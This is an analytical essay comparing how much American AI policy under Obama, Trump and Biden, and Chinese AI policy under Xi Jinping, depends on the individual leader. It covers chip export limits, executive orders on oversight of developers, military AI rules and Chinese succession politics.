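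The largest difference between AI and these weapons programmes is that private companies lead AI development. Fuhrmann and Horowitz know of no country that made a sustained effort to build nuclear weapons without a national leader's backing, whereas American companies developed their leading AI models without a president's order. Knowing who governs a country is therefore less useful for predicting whether it will have advanced AI than for predicting how its government will use, restrict or share it. Nixon could end the biological programme because the government owned the laboratories, employed the scientists and held the stockpile. A president today could cancel a military AI project in much the same way, but the companies would still have their models, staff and other customers.

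## How much of American AI policy has changed with the president?

American policy is a good test of whether leaders affect the use and control of AI more than its development. Three presidents have made AI policy in four administrations since 2012. Donald Trump led two of them, so his policies can be compared between terms as well as with those of Barack Obama and Joe Biden.

### What each president kept, altered or revoked

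| Part of the posture | Obama (to January 2017) | Trump (2017–21) | Biden (2021–25) | Trump (from 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for development | National research plan (2016) | Kept and extended the plan; AI order (2019) | Kept both; extended the plan; subsidies for chip factories (2022) | Replaced Biden's data-centre order; AI Action Plan (2025) |
| Control of exports | Blocked chips for Chinese supercomputers (2015) | Kept the limits; added Huawei (2019) and the chipmaker SMIC (2020) | Kept the limits; barred sales of the best AI chips to all of China (2022) | Scrapped a worldwide licensing rule (2025); stopped, allowed and again tightened sales to China |
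| Rules for military use | Directive on autonomous weapons (2012) | Kept it | Revised it lightly (2023); added a security memorandum (2024) | Revoked the memorandum; ordered a new version of the directive (2026) |
| Oversight of developers | No special rules | Told agencies to avoid rules that slow AI | Required reports on safety tests; founded a safety institute (2023) | Revoked the reports; renamed the institute (2025); sought early access to models and used export controls on them (2026) |
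| Agreements abroad | None of note | Endorsed the OECD's AI principles (2019) | Signed the Bletchley declaration on AI safety (2023); nuclear understanding with Xi (2024) | Refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration (2025); talks with China (2026) |

Presidents have agreed most about supporting AI development. The Obama administration's 2016 research plan had seven strategies. Trump's officials kept all seven in 2019 and added an eighth, on working with companies. Biden's officials kept those eight and added a ninth, on working with other countries. Biden also left in force Trump's order of February 2019, which told agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets and to share more data and computing power with researchers.

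Some of Trump's revocations of AI policy changed less than they seemed to. Days before leaving office, Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres. Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and issued his own, which still offered federal land but dropped Biden's conditions on clean energy. That month he also released his AI Action Plan, which lists nearly a hundred federal actions, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

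The directive on autonomous weapons has so far survived every change of president. The 2012 version, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, covered any weapon that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon site, called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change".

Trump may change the directive more. On 5 June 2026 he signed a memorandum that reversed several of Biden's oversight requirements for military AI (DefenseScoop, 2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The revision was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) discussed it in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The 90 days ended in early September, and no new version seems to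 have become public by early December, though the Pentagon could have changed the text without announcing it.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said a human would stay "in the loop" for critical decisions. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the policy's 2023 revision and on the research on rebel leaders and nuclear weapons, told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about an update because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. But practice can change a great deal even if the rule stays the same. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force in January 2026, and by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

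Trump broke most openly with Biden on oversight of AI developers. Loesel (2026) notes in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that Trump revoked Biden's order on safety tests within hours of taking office. The order had relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law.

The AI Safety Institute, which Biden's government had set up to test advanced models, changed less. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name left out "safety", but the office went on testing models, and its tasks under the Action Plan included looking for risks to national security.

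### Chip sales to China

Chip controls are the easiest part of American AI policy to measure, because Nvidia publishes the processing power of its chips. The October 2022 rules let Nvidia sell China the H800, which calculated as fast as Nvidia's best model but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Biden's officials blocked those sales a year later, and Nvidia began selling China the much weaker H20 instead.

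| Period | President | Strongest Nvidia AI chip that Chinese buyers could legally get | Processing power (H20 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to October 2023 | Biden | H800 | 6.7 |
| Early 2024 to April 2025 | Biden, then Trump | H20 | 1 |
| April to July 2025 | Trump | Weaker chips than the H20 | Below 1 |
| July to December 2025 | Trump | H20, under licence | 1 |
| From December 2025 | Trump | H200, under licence | 6.7 |

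The limit on AI chip exports to China didn't change when Trump replaced Biden in January 2025. Biden had cut it by a factor of almost seven during his term, and Trump later raised it by the same factor. Trump was stricter than Biden by May 2025, having stopped H20 sales, but more permissive by January 2026, having agreed to license the H200 for a 25 per cent cut of the revenue.

The measure has limits. The H800 was nearly as good as anything Nvidia sold in 2023, but by late 2025 the H200 was a generation behind the Blackwell chips, which Trump kept off the Chinese market. Relative to the best chips available, his rules were therefore still stricter than those of early 2023.

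The tightening of November 2026 was probably a smaller change than the earlier ones, since Bessent saw no need for new limits on older chips. It came three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

### From light regulation to blocking a model

For more than a year Trump's government mostly left AI developers alone, and Loesel still described its approach as hands-off on 7 May 2026. But in April the AI company Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model highly capable of finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Officials drafted an order that would have asked developers to give the government access to such models 90 days before release. Trump postponed the signing in May, then on 2 June signed a version that asked for access 30 days before release, as Washington Technology's *Trump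 signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports.

The text of the new order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), differs from Biden's in almost every detail:

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What developers do | Report the results of safety tests | Offer access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners |
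| Is it compulsory? | Yes | No |
| Which models it covers | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Those above a threshold set with classified tests of hacking ability |
| Who runs it | The Commerce Department | The National Security Agency picks the models; several departments run the scheme |
| Power to block a release | None | None; it disclaims any compulsory licensing |

Trump's order was the weaker of the two on paper, but ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and its public version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to, and the administration cleared a general release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump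 Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes this sequence. The administration reportedly completed its "voluntary framework" in early August but kept it secret. It was still unpublished in October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Critics from several camps have described the result as de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that a supposedly voluntary programme had become mandatory pre-approval. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some companies that had welcomed Trump's light touch began to miss Biden's rules. Biden had asked companies for more paperwork but had never taken a model off the market.

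Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* disputes that June 2026 was a change of course, arguing that Trump has always preferred broad personal discretion to ordinary rules and that the AI order continued that habit. This is persuasive about his method, since officials also decided chip licences company by company and were free to change their minds. But government control over developers went from almost none in May to deciding in June whether a product could go on sale. That can reasonably be counted as a within-tenure reversal, meaning a large change of policy under the same leader.

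### One president compared with himself

Trump's government made three such reversals between January 2025 and early December 2026: on chip sales in 2025, on oversight of developers in June 2026, and on chip sales again that November.

A gap in policy between two presidents is evidence of a leader effect only if it is larger than these reversals, which happened under one president. Otherwise, the gap could have arisen without a change of president.

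By this standard, the difference between Biden and Trump on chips is not clear evidence of a leader effect, because Trump has been both stricter and more lenient than Biden at different times. The same is true of oversight. In May 2025 he supervised developers much less than Biden had, and in July 2026 he controlled their releases much more. The two presidents differ only modestly on military rules, but this difference is stronger evidence of a leader effect because Trump hasn't reversed himself. The clearest example is the replacement of Biden's memorandum. They hardly differ on support for development.

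The benchmark can also mislead, because it counts every reversal as random variation. Some presidents reverse themselves more than others, and that tendency may be a leader effect. Biden tightened chip exports in 2022, 2023 and 2024 and never loosened them substantially. Trump had made a similar reversal in his first term. In April 2018 his Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, for seven years. A month later Trump announced that he was working with Xi to get ZTE back into business, and in July he let ZTE buy American parts again after it paid a $1 billion fine.

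Like the chip deals, the 2018 episode involved a ban, a conversation with China's leader, a payment and a reversal. Most of Trump's senior advisers were different then, and ChatGPT had not been released, so neither his current staff nor recent progress in AI can explain the pattern. Two presidents are too few to measure how much volatility is normal. Still, the evidence suggests that Trump has personally affected how often chip policy changes more than how strict it is.

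### President, party, advisers or firms?

The revocation of Biden's order owes more to the Republican Party than to Trump's own views. The party's 2024 platform promised to repeal it, and almost any Republican president would probably have done so. Kamala Harris, the most plausible alternative president, had announced the AI Safety Institute as vice-president and would almost certainly have kept the order. The election therefore mattered, but mainly because it brought a different support coalition to power.

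Party affiliation explains the chip sales less well. In October 2025 the Republican-led Senate passed a defence bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Congress dropped the clause in December, after Nvidia and the White House opposed it. Trump went against many politicians in his own coalition, and a more conventional Republican president might well have refused to license the H200. The chip sales are the best evidence in the American record for a president's personal effect on an important AI decision. They also fit Elizabeth Saunders's claim that few people around the president can now restrain him.

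Nvidia's lobbying makes it harder to attribute the sales to Trump alone. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied him directly for them. A company can have that much influence only if the president is willing to listen, but Nvidia would have lobbied any president. It is also hard to tell how much difference Trump made with the government's programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems, which he ordered in July 2025. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the programme to serve as a tool of economic statecraft and warn against merely approving deals that companies would have made anyway. If the programme only approves such deals, Trump's order changes very little.

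The June 2026 order seems to owe more to advisers and events. A new hacking ability in a commercial model would have alarmed any government, and officials had argued for months about how to respond. As far as is publicly known, Trump's own contribution was to delay the order and accept a weaker version. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) stresses the shorter period of access, which suited the companies.

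A more general theory also suggests that another president would have moved in the same direction. In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue that governments want to use private technology companies' expertise and also control what the companies do, but that it is hard to do both. Fast technical progress makes governments want to leave the experts free, while strong rivalry with other powers makes them want control. When both pressures are strong, the theory predicts strict rules with penalties. Johansen and Kruck find that the theory explains decades of changes in American policy on autonomous weapons better than domestic politics does.

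Mythos increased both pressures, so their theory fits the turn towards control in 2026. But the theory predicts binding rules, whereas Trump's government used a secret framework and an action against one company, Anthropic. Anthropic was also in a long dispute with the government over limits on military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials wanted to punish Anthropic more than they feared the model. This is probably not the whole explanation, because officials made a request to OpenAI two weeks later, and OpenAI had no such dispute with the government. But they only asked OpenAI, whereas they compelled Anthropic, which suggests that the dispute affected how they treated Anthropic.

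Even the Center for American Progress, a think tank very critical of Trump, accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. Most presidents would probably have sought some control over such models by mid-2026, but the secrecy and the unequal treatment of companies seem due more to Trump.

### "Super intelligence"

Trump's renaming of AI is a much smaller matter, but it shows his personal influence unusually clearly. On 22 September 2026, he announced that official documents would call the technology "super intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He signed an executive order making the change a week later, after a White House meeting with technology executives (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

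None of the other explanations accounts well for Trump's renaming of AI as "superintelligence". China's progress gave no reason to change the name, and no large group of Republican voters had asked for it. Technology companies already used the word, but usually for a future system that surpasses human abilities, whereas Trump applied it to everything the government had been calling AI. His order borrows the United States Code's definition of artificial intelligence, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). His January 2025 order had used the same definition for "artificial intelligence", as the text in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* shows. It is hard to imagine Harris or a Republican other than Trump making this change.

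In the formula *c* × *d*, *d* is therefore close to its maximum, and the results show how *c* varies. Trump's order covers the executive branch but not statutes. He also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*), but only Congress can change the wording of the law.

Giella found that agencies had mostly complied by December, though not thoroughly. A State Department page described one project as an effort on "Super Intelligence" but then used "AI" four times. Half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement still had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep the old term. A president can change the federal government's vocabulary within weeks, even when his reason seems to be mainly personal taste, but he has much less control outside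 the offices that answer to him.

### What holds policy in place

Congress could do more than anyone else to make AI policy outlast a president, but so far it has left oversight of developers to the executive branch. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, so Congress would have to pass it by July 2027 for those parts to be in force when the next president takes office.

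Congress has done more about military AI, because it passes a defence bill every year. The bill for 2026 contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to the Institute for Law & AI, including one for a committee of senior Pentagon officials to prepare policy on very advanced systems. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft of the next bill that would write the existing directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. No president could then remove the phrase alone, but the draft doesn't define how much judgement is appropriate, so the Pentagon would keep much of its freedom.

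State laws preserve some of Biden's policy. In September 2025 California required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as Biden's revoked order. It also affects developers based elsewhere, because they want to sell in California. Trump has tried to remove such laws, but he lacked the support in Congress to do it easily. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a federal ban on state AI rules, and that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws.

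The courts have been a weaker check. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the dispute over military use of its models. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). By then the conflict had lasted about nine months. Courts can eventually overturn a president's decision, but AI companies release new models faster than judges rule, and the judges in this case disagreed with each other.

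Private investment is the most reliable source of continuity between presidents, although it protects only AI development. The White House credits Trump with historic investment commitments. On his second day in office he announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, but builders had started work on its first site, in Texas, in 2024, while Biden was president. A president can speed up permits or obstruct imports of equipment, but companies that have spent such sums will press any successor to let them continue.

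### After January 2029

Federal support for AI development, including spending and data centres, would very probably continue under any likely successor to Trump. Both parties have backed it, companies and universities depend on it, and it has already lasted through three changes of president. A Democrat might restore Biden's conditions on clean energy or labour, and would probably drop the campaign against "woke AI" in government.

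The ban on selling China the best chips also looks durable. Biden introduced it, Trump kept it while repeatedly reversing his policy on older chips, and many members of both parties want it stricter. Licences for older chips are much less secure, because the next president could end them. Nvidia would object, but few politicians would. If China's own chip industry has improved enough by then, the licences may not matter much to either country.

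The requirement for human judgement in military policy will probably remain in some form, especially if Congress writes it into law. Trump's June 2026 memorandum is as easy to revoke as the Biden memorandum it replaced. New organisations are harder to undo. A Pentagon memo of late November set deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command is due to start work by October 2027, so by January 2029 it would have had more than a year to acquire officers, contracts and supporters in Congress.

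Oversight of developers is the hardest to predict. Some testing of powerful models before release will probably continue, because the danger that prompted it won't disappear and companies have already adapted to it. The present arrangement is more fragile because it depends on an unpublished framework, the government's readiness to use export controls and companies' fear of being treated like Anthropic. The next president could turn it into public rules, use the same discretion for different purposes or abandon it in a day.

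The American position on international agreements depends most directly on who is president, since a president can make or drop a political commitment without a vote. The name "super intelligence" is probably the least likely to last. A Democrat would have good reason to abandon it, and a Republican who owed his position to Trump might keep it for a while to avoid offending Trump's supporters.

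## How much of China's AI policy is Xi Jinping's?

China has had the same leader since 2012, so its AI policy can't be compared across leaders. The best substitutes are what Chinese governments did about technology before then and what the most plausible alternative leader, Li Keqiang, wanted. Li had seemed likely to succeed Hu Jintao as party leader until the party ranked Xi above him in 2007. He then served under Xi as premier, the head of the government, from 2013 to 2023. His record is better evidence of what another leader would have done than speculation about a hypothetical politician, but it is imperfect because a premier can't openly contradict the party leader.

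### Planning before Xi

The Communist Party has planned science from the centre since the 1950s, when a 12-year plan helped produce China's nuclear weapons and space programme. In January 2006 Hu's government began a new 15-year plan. *China's 15-year science and technology plan* (Cao, Suttmeier and Simon, 2006) describes how officials made it. From 2003, more than 2,000 scientists, engineers and executives studied 20 subjects, including national defence. Officials then rewrote the reports in private and bargained over priorities until Premier Wen Jiabao had to step in and narrow the list.

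The drafters argued most about foreign technology. Some economists wanted China to keep acquiring it from multinational companies. Most scientists and engineers thought those companies would never hand over their best technology, and that royalties were eating up Chinese manufacturers' thin profits. The scientists largely won, and the government promised to limit China's dependence on imported technology to 30 per cent. The State Council's *The National Medium- and Long-Term Program for Science and Technology Development (2006-2020)* states that "core technologies cannot be purchased" in areas critical to the economy and security. The plan also included a large state project on chips and basic software, and research on intelligent sensors and service robots.

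Self-reliance in technology was therefore official policy almost seven years before Xi took power. China's spending on research and development, as a share of economic output, also rose at a similar rate under Hu and Xi. It was 1.34 per cent in 2005, about 1.9 per cent in 2012 and about 2.7 per cent in 2024, which is an increase of about 0.08 percentage points a year in Hu's last seven years and about 0.07 points a year under Xi.

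### The plans made under Xi

| Date | Plan | Party leader and premier | Main content on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2006 | Long-term science plan | Hu Jintao, Wen Jiabao | Home-grown technology; chips and basic software |
| May 2016 | "Internet Plus" AI plan | Xi Jinping, Li Keqiang | Three years of support for AI in industry and start-ups |
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | Xi Jinping, Li Keqiang | World's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 |
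| August 2025 | "AI Plus" | Xi Jinping, Li Qiang | AI applications in over 70% use by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Xi Jinping, Li Qiang | "Extraordinary measures" for AI and other technologies; AI in warfare |

The 2017 plan made China's AI ambitions famous abroad. It called for China to keep pace with the world's best by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025 and lead overall by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. In July 2026 Xi put China's "core smart economy industries" at 1 trillion yuan or more. If he was counting the same companies, China reached the 2030 figure four years early, but officials may have widened the category.

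Much of the 2017 plan was not new. It drew on the chip and software project of 2006, and the government had already issued an AI plan in 2016, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (2022). "Internet Plus" was Li Keqiang's slogan, and his State Council issued the 2017 plan. Outside events also explain the timing. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of Go, a game with great prestige in China, and in October the Obama administration published its AI research plan. Li would very probably have issued a similar plan had he led the party.

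Xi's attention to AI is easier to measure than most leaders', because the Politburo, the party's top body of about two dozen people, holds a study session on a single subject about every six weeks, and he speaks at each one. People's Daily Online's official list, *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, includes 24 sessions between October 2022 and April 2026. One, in April 2025, was on AI, and another was on "future industries". Others covered religion, disaster relief and the history of China's borderlands. The only earlier session on AI was in October 2018. AI evidently matters to Xi, but the sessions suggest it is one of many concerns.

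Xi's message on AI hardly changed between the Politburo study sessions of 2018 and 2025. In 2018 he wanted core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" and AI that was "secure, reliable, and controllable", according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). He repeated both ideas in 2025, according to the readout in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He also demanded high-end chips, warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology and respond to emergencies. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of comments on the 2025 session, Helen Toner is struck by how consistent the party's message stayed while the technology changed. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou think Xi's speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing safety policy.

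Xi chaired both sessions, so this consistency could come from one stable leader as easily as from a stable bureaucracy. The 2006 plan is better evidence that the system shapes policy, since Xi did not lead the party when it was written. Another contributor, Kevin Neville, adds that American chip controls and a volatile world economy put pressure on every large government, so China's response needs no special explanation.

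The tone of policy documents is no better a guide to Xi's preferences, because readers disagree about it. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers found an air of confidence in the 15th Five-Year Plan. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the same plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

### Ministries, provinces and companies

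Xi and the State Council set goals that others have to meet. The State Council addressed AI Plus to every provincial government and ministry (CSET, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation*, 2025). The planning commission and the energy administration then wrote a version for power and fuel, and another plan promised 1,000 model companies in manufacturing (CSET, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*). The industry ministry had similarly issued its own plan in December 2017, five months after the first national AI plan.

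Provincial officials compete for promotion, and a data centre or robot factory gives them a visible success. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He has to restrain the provinces, so their push into these industries doesn't come only from him, although they chose them partly because he had favoured them.

Officials can also ignore Xi's directives. In a speech that a party journal published in October 2026, he admitted that some are applied wrongly or not at all, according to Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026). In the same article, Asia Society researchers warn against assuming that Xi's dominance makes him all-powerful in a party of about 100 million members.

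*From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) notes that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the state set targets. DeepSeek, whose models impressed the world in early 2025, grew out of a hedge fund. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks that Xi's government accepts a role of supplying money, data and computing power while leaving the breakthroughs to the market. The government also cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching human-level AI first. Support for AI development would therefore probably be much the same under another leader.

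### Self-reliance and security

The American bans on supplying ZTE and on selling China the best AI chips would have given any Chinese leader a reason to want domestic chips, so Xi's own effect must be on how much China is willing to sacrifice for independence.

The most telling case came in 2025, when Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip after Trump let sales resume, although many of those companies wanted more computing power. A leader who cared more about growth might have let them buy Nvidia's chips while China built up its own industry. People close to the government have held such views, including the economists who lost the argument before 2006. But Washington had stopped the same sales only three months earlier, so any cautious leader might have refused to rely on them. Xi probably made the policy stricter, but it is unclear by how much.

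China's own export controls depend more on its dominance of rare earth refining than on Xi. Its companies refine most of the world's rare earths, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. In October 2025 Beijing announced broad new licensing rules for exporting them, then suspended the rules within weeks as part of a truce with Trump. Hu's government had used the same leverage in 2010, when shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped during a dispute over a detained fishing captain.

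Security also means control over what people read. In 2023 the internet regulator softened its draft rules for public AI services after companies and experts objected, but it still required the services to reflect "core socialist values". CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) concludes that Xi sees AI as more of a help than a threat to the party's control of the internet. The party censored the internet long before Xi took power, and any plausible leader would have extended that censorship to chatbots.

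### The crackdown on technology companies

In November 2020 Chinese regulators blocked the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have raised at least $34 billion, a world record. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the regulators the previous month, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had personally decided to halt the sale. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba, Ma's other company, 18.2 billion yuan. That summer they removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it listed in New York, banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and limited children to three hours of online games a week.

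Some of this would have happened under any leader. Financial regulators had worried about Ant's lending for years, and other governments were also turning against large technology companies. The American Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and the European Commission proposed new rules for big platforms that December. Li Keqiang, however, had called for "inclusive and prudent" supervision of new industries. He would probably have accepted action against monopolies, but it is harder to imagine him abolishing most of the tutoring industry at once. The breadth and speed of the campaign are the clearest sign of Xi's personal influence on China's technology policy, much as the H200 licences are the clearest sign of Trump's influence on America's.

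The campaign also shows the limits of that influence. As growth slowed in 2022, officials began promising to end it. In July 2023 they fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan and declared most of the problems solved. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a televised meeting of entrepreneurs, along with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. A week later Alibaba announced it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. The policy was reversed while Xi was still in power. As far as is publicly known, nobody in the party forced him to change course, but he needed growth and, after the American chip controls, the companies.

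The lasting harm to AI is uncertainty, because investors who remember 2021 know that Xi could change his mind again. This fits Blattman and colleagues' finding that private investment was lower under personal rule, on one measure of such rule. But the damage has not been crippling. By March 2026, Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models, according to Caixin Global.

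### AI "under human control"

In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must ensure that AI is "always under human control", according to the *Full text* (2026) of his speech. The word "controllable" has appeared throughout Chinese AI policy since 2017, with more than one meaning. In the phrase that CSET translates as "autonomously controllable", it means that foreigners can't cut off the supply. In "secure, reliable, and controllable", it describes the AI system itself. Chinese officials can therefore use the word both to promote local chips and to warn about dangerous AI systems.

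Any leader of the party would probably endorse both ideas. The party doesn't tolerate independent churches, newspapers or armies, and it would have no reason to tolerate independent AI. Leaders elsewhere make the same promise, as Biden did when he and Xi agreed to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. In the DigiChina forum, Scott Singer calls the 2025 speech Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI's dangers up to then, but Wagner and Zhou point out that Xi named no particular technology or danger. We can't tell from a speech how much progress he would give up for safety. Refusing to deploy a useful but risky system would be much better evidence.

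Xi has had more influence on China's diplomacy. He proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and by the time of the 2026 conference China had set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. He also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Deng Xiaoping had advised China to keep a low profile abroad, and Hu followed that advice more closely than Xi has. Another leader would probably have joined international talks on AI without trying to found an organisation to host them. However, Toner links the prominence of AI diplomacy to America's retreat from international leadership, which would have tempted other Chinese leaders too.

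### An army without most of its commanders

Chinese military planners have long adjusted their doctrine to new technology. In 1993, under Jiang Zemin, they began preparing for "high-technology" wars after the American victory in the Gulf War. Under Hu in 2004 the term became "informatised", and in 2019, under Xi, a government paper described war as becoming "intelligentised", a term that refers mainly to AI. The 15th Five-Year Plan prioritises this latest shift, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems, according to Janes, a defence publisher. The pattern has held under three successive leaders, and rivalry with the United States explains it better than any one of them does.

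The 2017 AI plan lists command, decision-making, simulation and equipment as military uses of AI, and calls for civilian laboratories and the armed forces to share technology. China's rules on using AI weapons are much vaguer. In 2018 Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but their definition covered only weapons few armies would want, because, among other things, nobody could stop them once they had started.

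Xi himself has shaped who is left to carry out the plans. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, had seven members in 2022. By October 2026 it had only two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who is known for investigating corruption. Two of the five who were removed, Li Shangfu and Zhang Youxia, had each run the department that buys the armed forces' weapons.

An officer who approves a contract for an unproven AI system from a new supplier takes a risk that he can avoid by waiting. If the system fails in trials, he has reason to hide the failure, as Saddam Hussein's scientists did. Honest testing matters more for AI than for most equipment, because an AI system can work well in a demonstration and badly in unfamiliar conditions. The purge also removes the senior officers who could have told Xi that a weapon wasn't ready.

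The purge could eventually improve China's weapons, because corrupt procurement also produces bad ones and honest officials could do better. Engineers have also kept working through the purge. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, when several senior generals had already gone, the armed forces displayed new unmanned aircraft and large underwater drones, although a parade proves only that the hardware exists. China will most likely continue to build autonomous weapons on schedule but take longer to fit them into a force whose branches can fight together.

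Hu also dismissed corrupt generals, but on a much smaller scale than Xi. Another leader of Xi's generation would therefore probably have adopted the same military AI plans but kept more of the people needed to carry them out.

### The succession as it stands

The party's Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October 2026 and decided to hold the next party congress in the second half of 2027, according to ETNews's *내 후계자는 없다* (2026). It is expected that autumn. Local party bodies are to choose 2,360 delegates by the end of June and must reject anyone they judge politically unfit, however good their record is otherwise. The congress elects a new Central Committee, which elects the general secretary. A fourth term would keep Xi in power until 2032, when he will be 79.

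Xi has named no successor. Asia Society researchers quoted by Infobae point out that naming one would give power to somebody he couldn't fully control. Being named is also dangerous for the heir. In Lote and Solheim's *Hvem skal styre Kina etter Xi Jinping?* (2026), the Norwegian scholar Heidi Østbø Haugen compares being named to having a target on the back of one's jacket.

Observers mention two possible successors to Xi: Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, and Yuan Jiajun, a rocket scientist who runs the city of Chongqing. Both are 64 and would be about 70 in 2032. Before Xi, the party normally retired its top leaders at 68. Unless the party keeps ignoring that custom, the next leader will be someone few outsiders are discussing.

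On 24 November 2026, Xinhua's two-sentence notice *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026) announced that the party's disciplinary body was investigating Chen Jining, Shanghai's party chief and a Politburo member, for "suspected severe violations of discipline and laws". Chen, who is 62, had been president of Tsinghua University, environment minister and mayor of Beijing, according to Lin's *Shanghai Party Chief Chen Jining Under Investigation* (2026). The Straits Times' *Shanghai party pledges loyalty to Beijing as top official faces investigation* (2026) reports that he had seemed a possible candidate for the Standing Committee in 2027.

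The reason is unknown. Bishop (2026) writes in *Another Politburo member goes down* that the announcement was a surprise because recent rumours had been about Yuan. No public information connects the case with AI, although Shanghai is one of China's main AI centres and home to WAICO.

Chen is the fourth member of the present Politburo to fall, whereas the Politburos that took office in 2002, 2007 and 2012 each lost one member to an investigation during their terms. The member who fell in 2006 was, like Chen, Shanghai's party chief. Xi took over the city the following March and joined the Standing Committee that autumn, so whoever replaces Chen will attract attention. Xi's investigators have also reached into the Central Committee, which would formally choose his successor. About one in six of its full members (35 of 205) have come under investigation or lost their seats in the legislature.

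### Three routes from here

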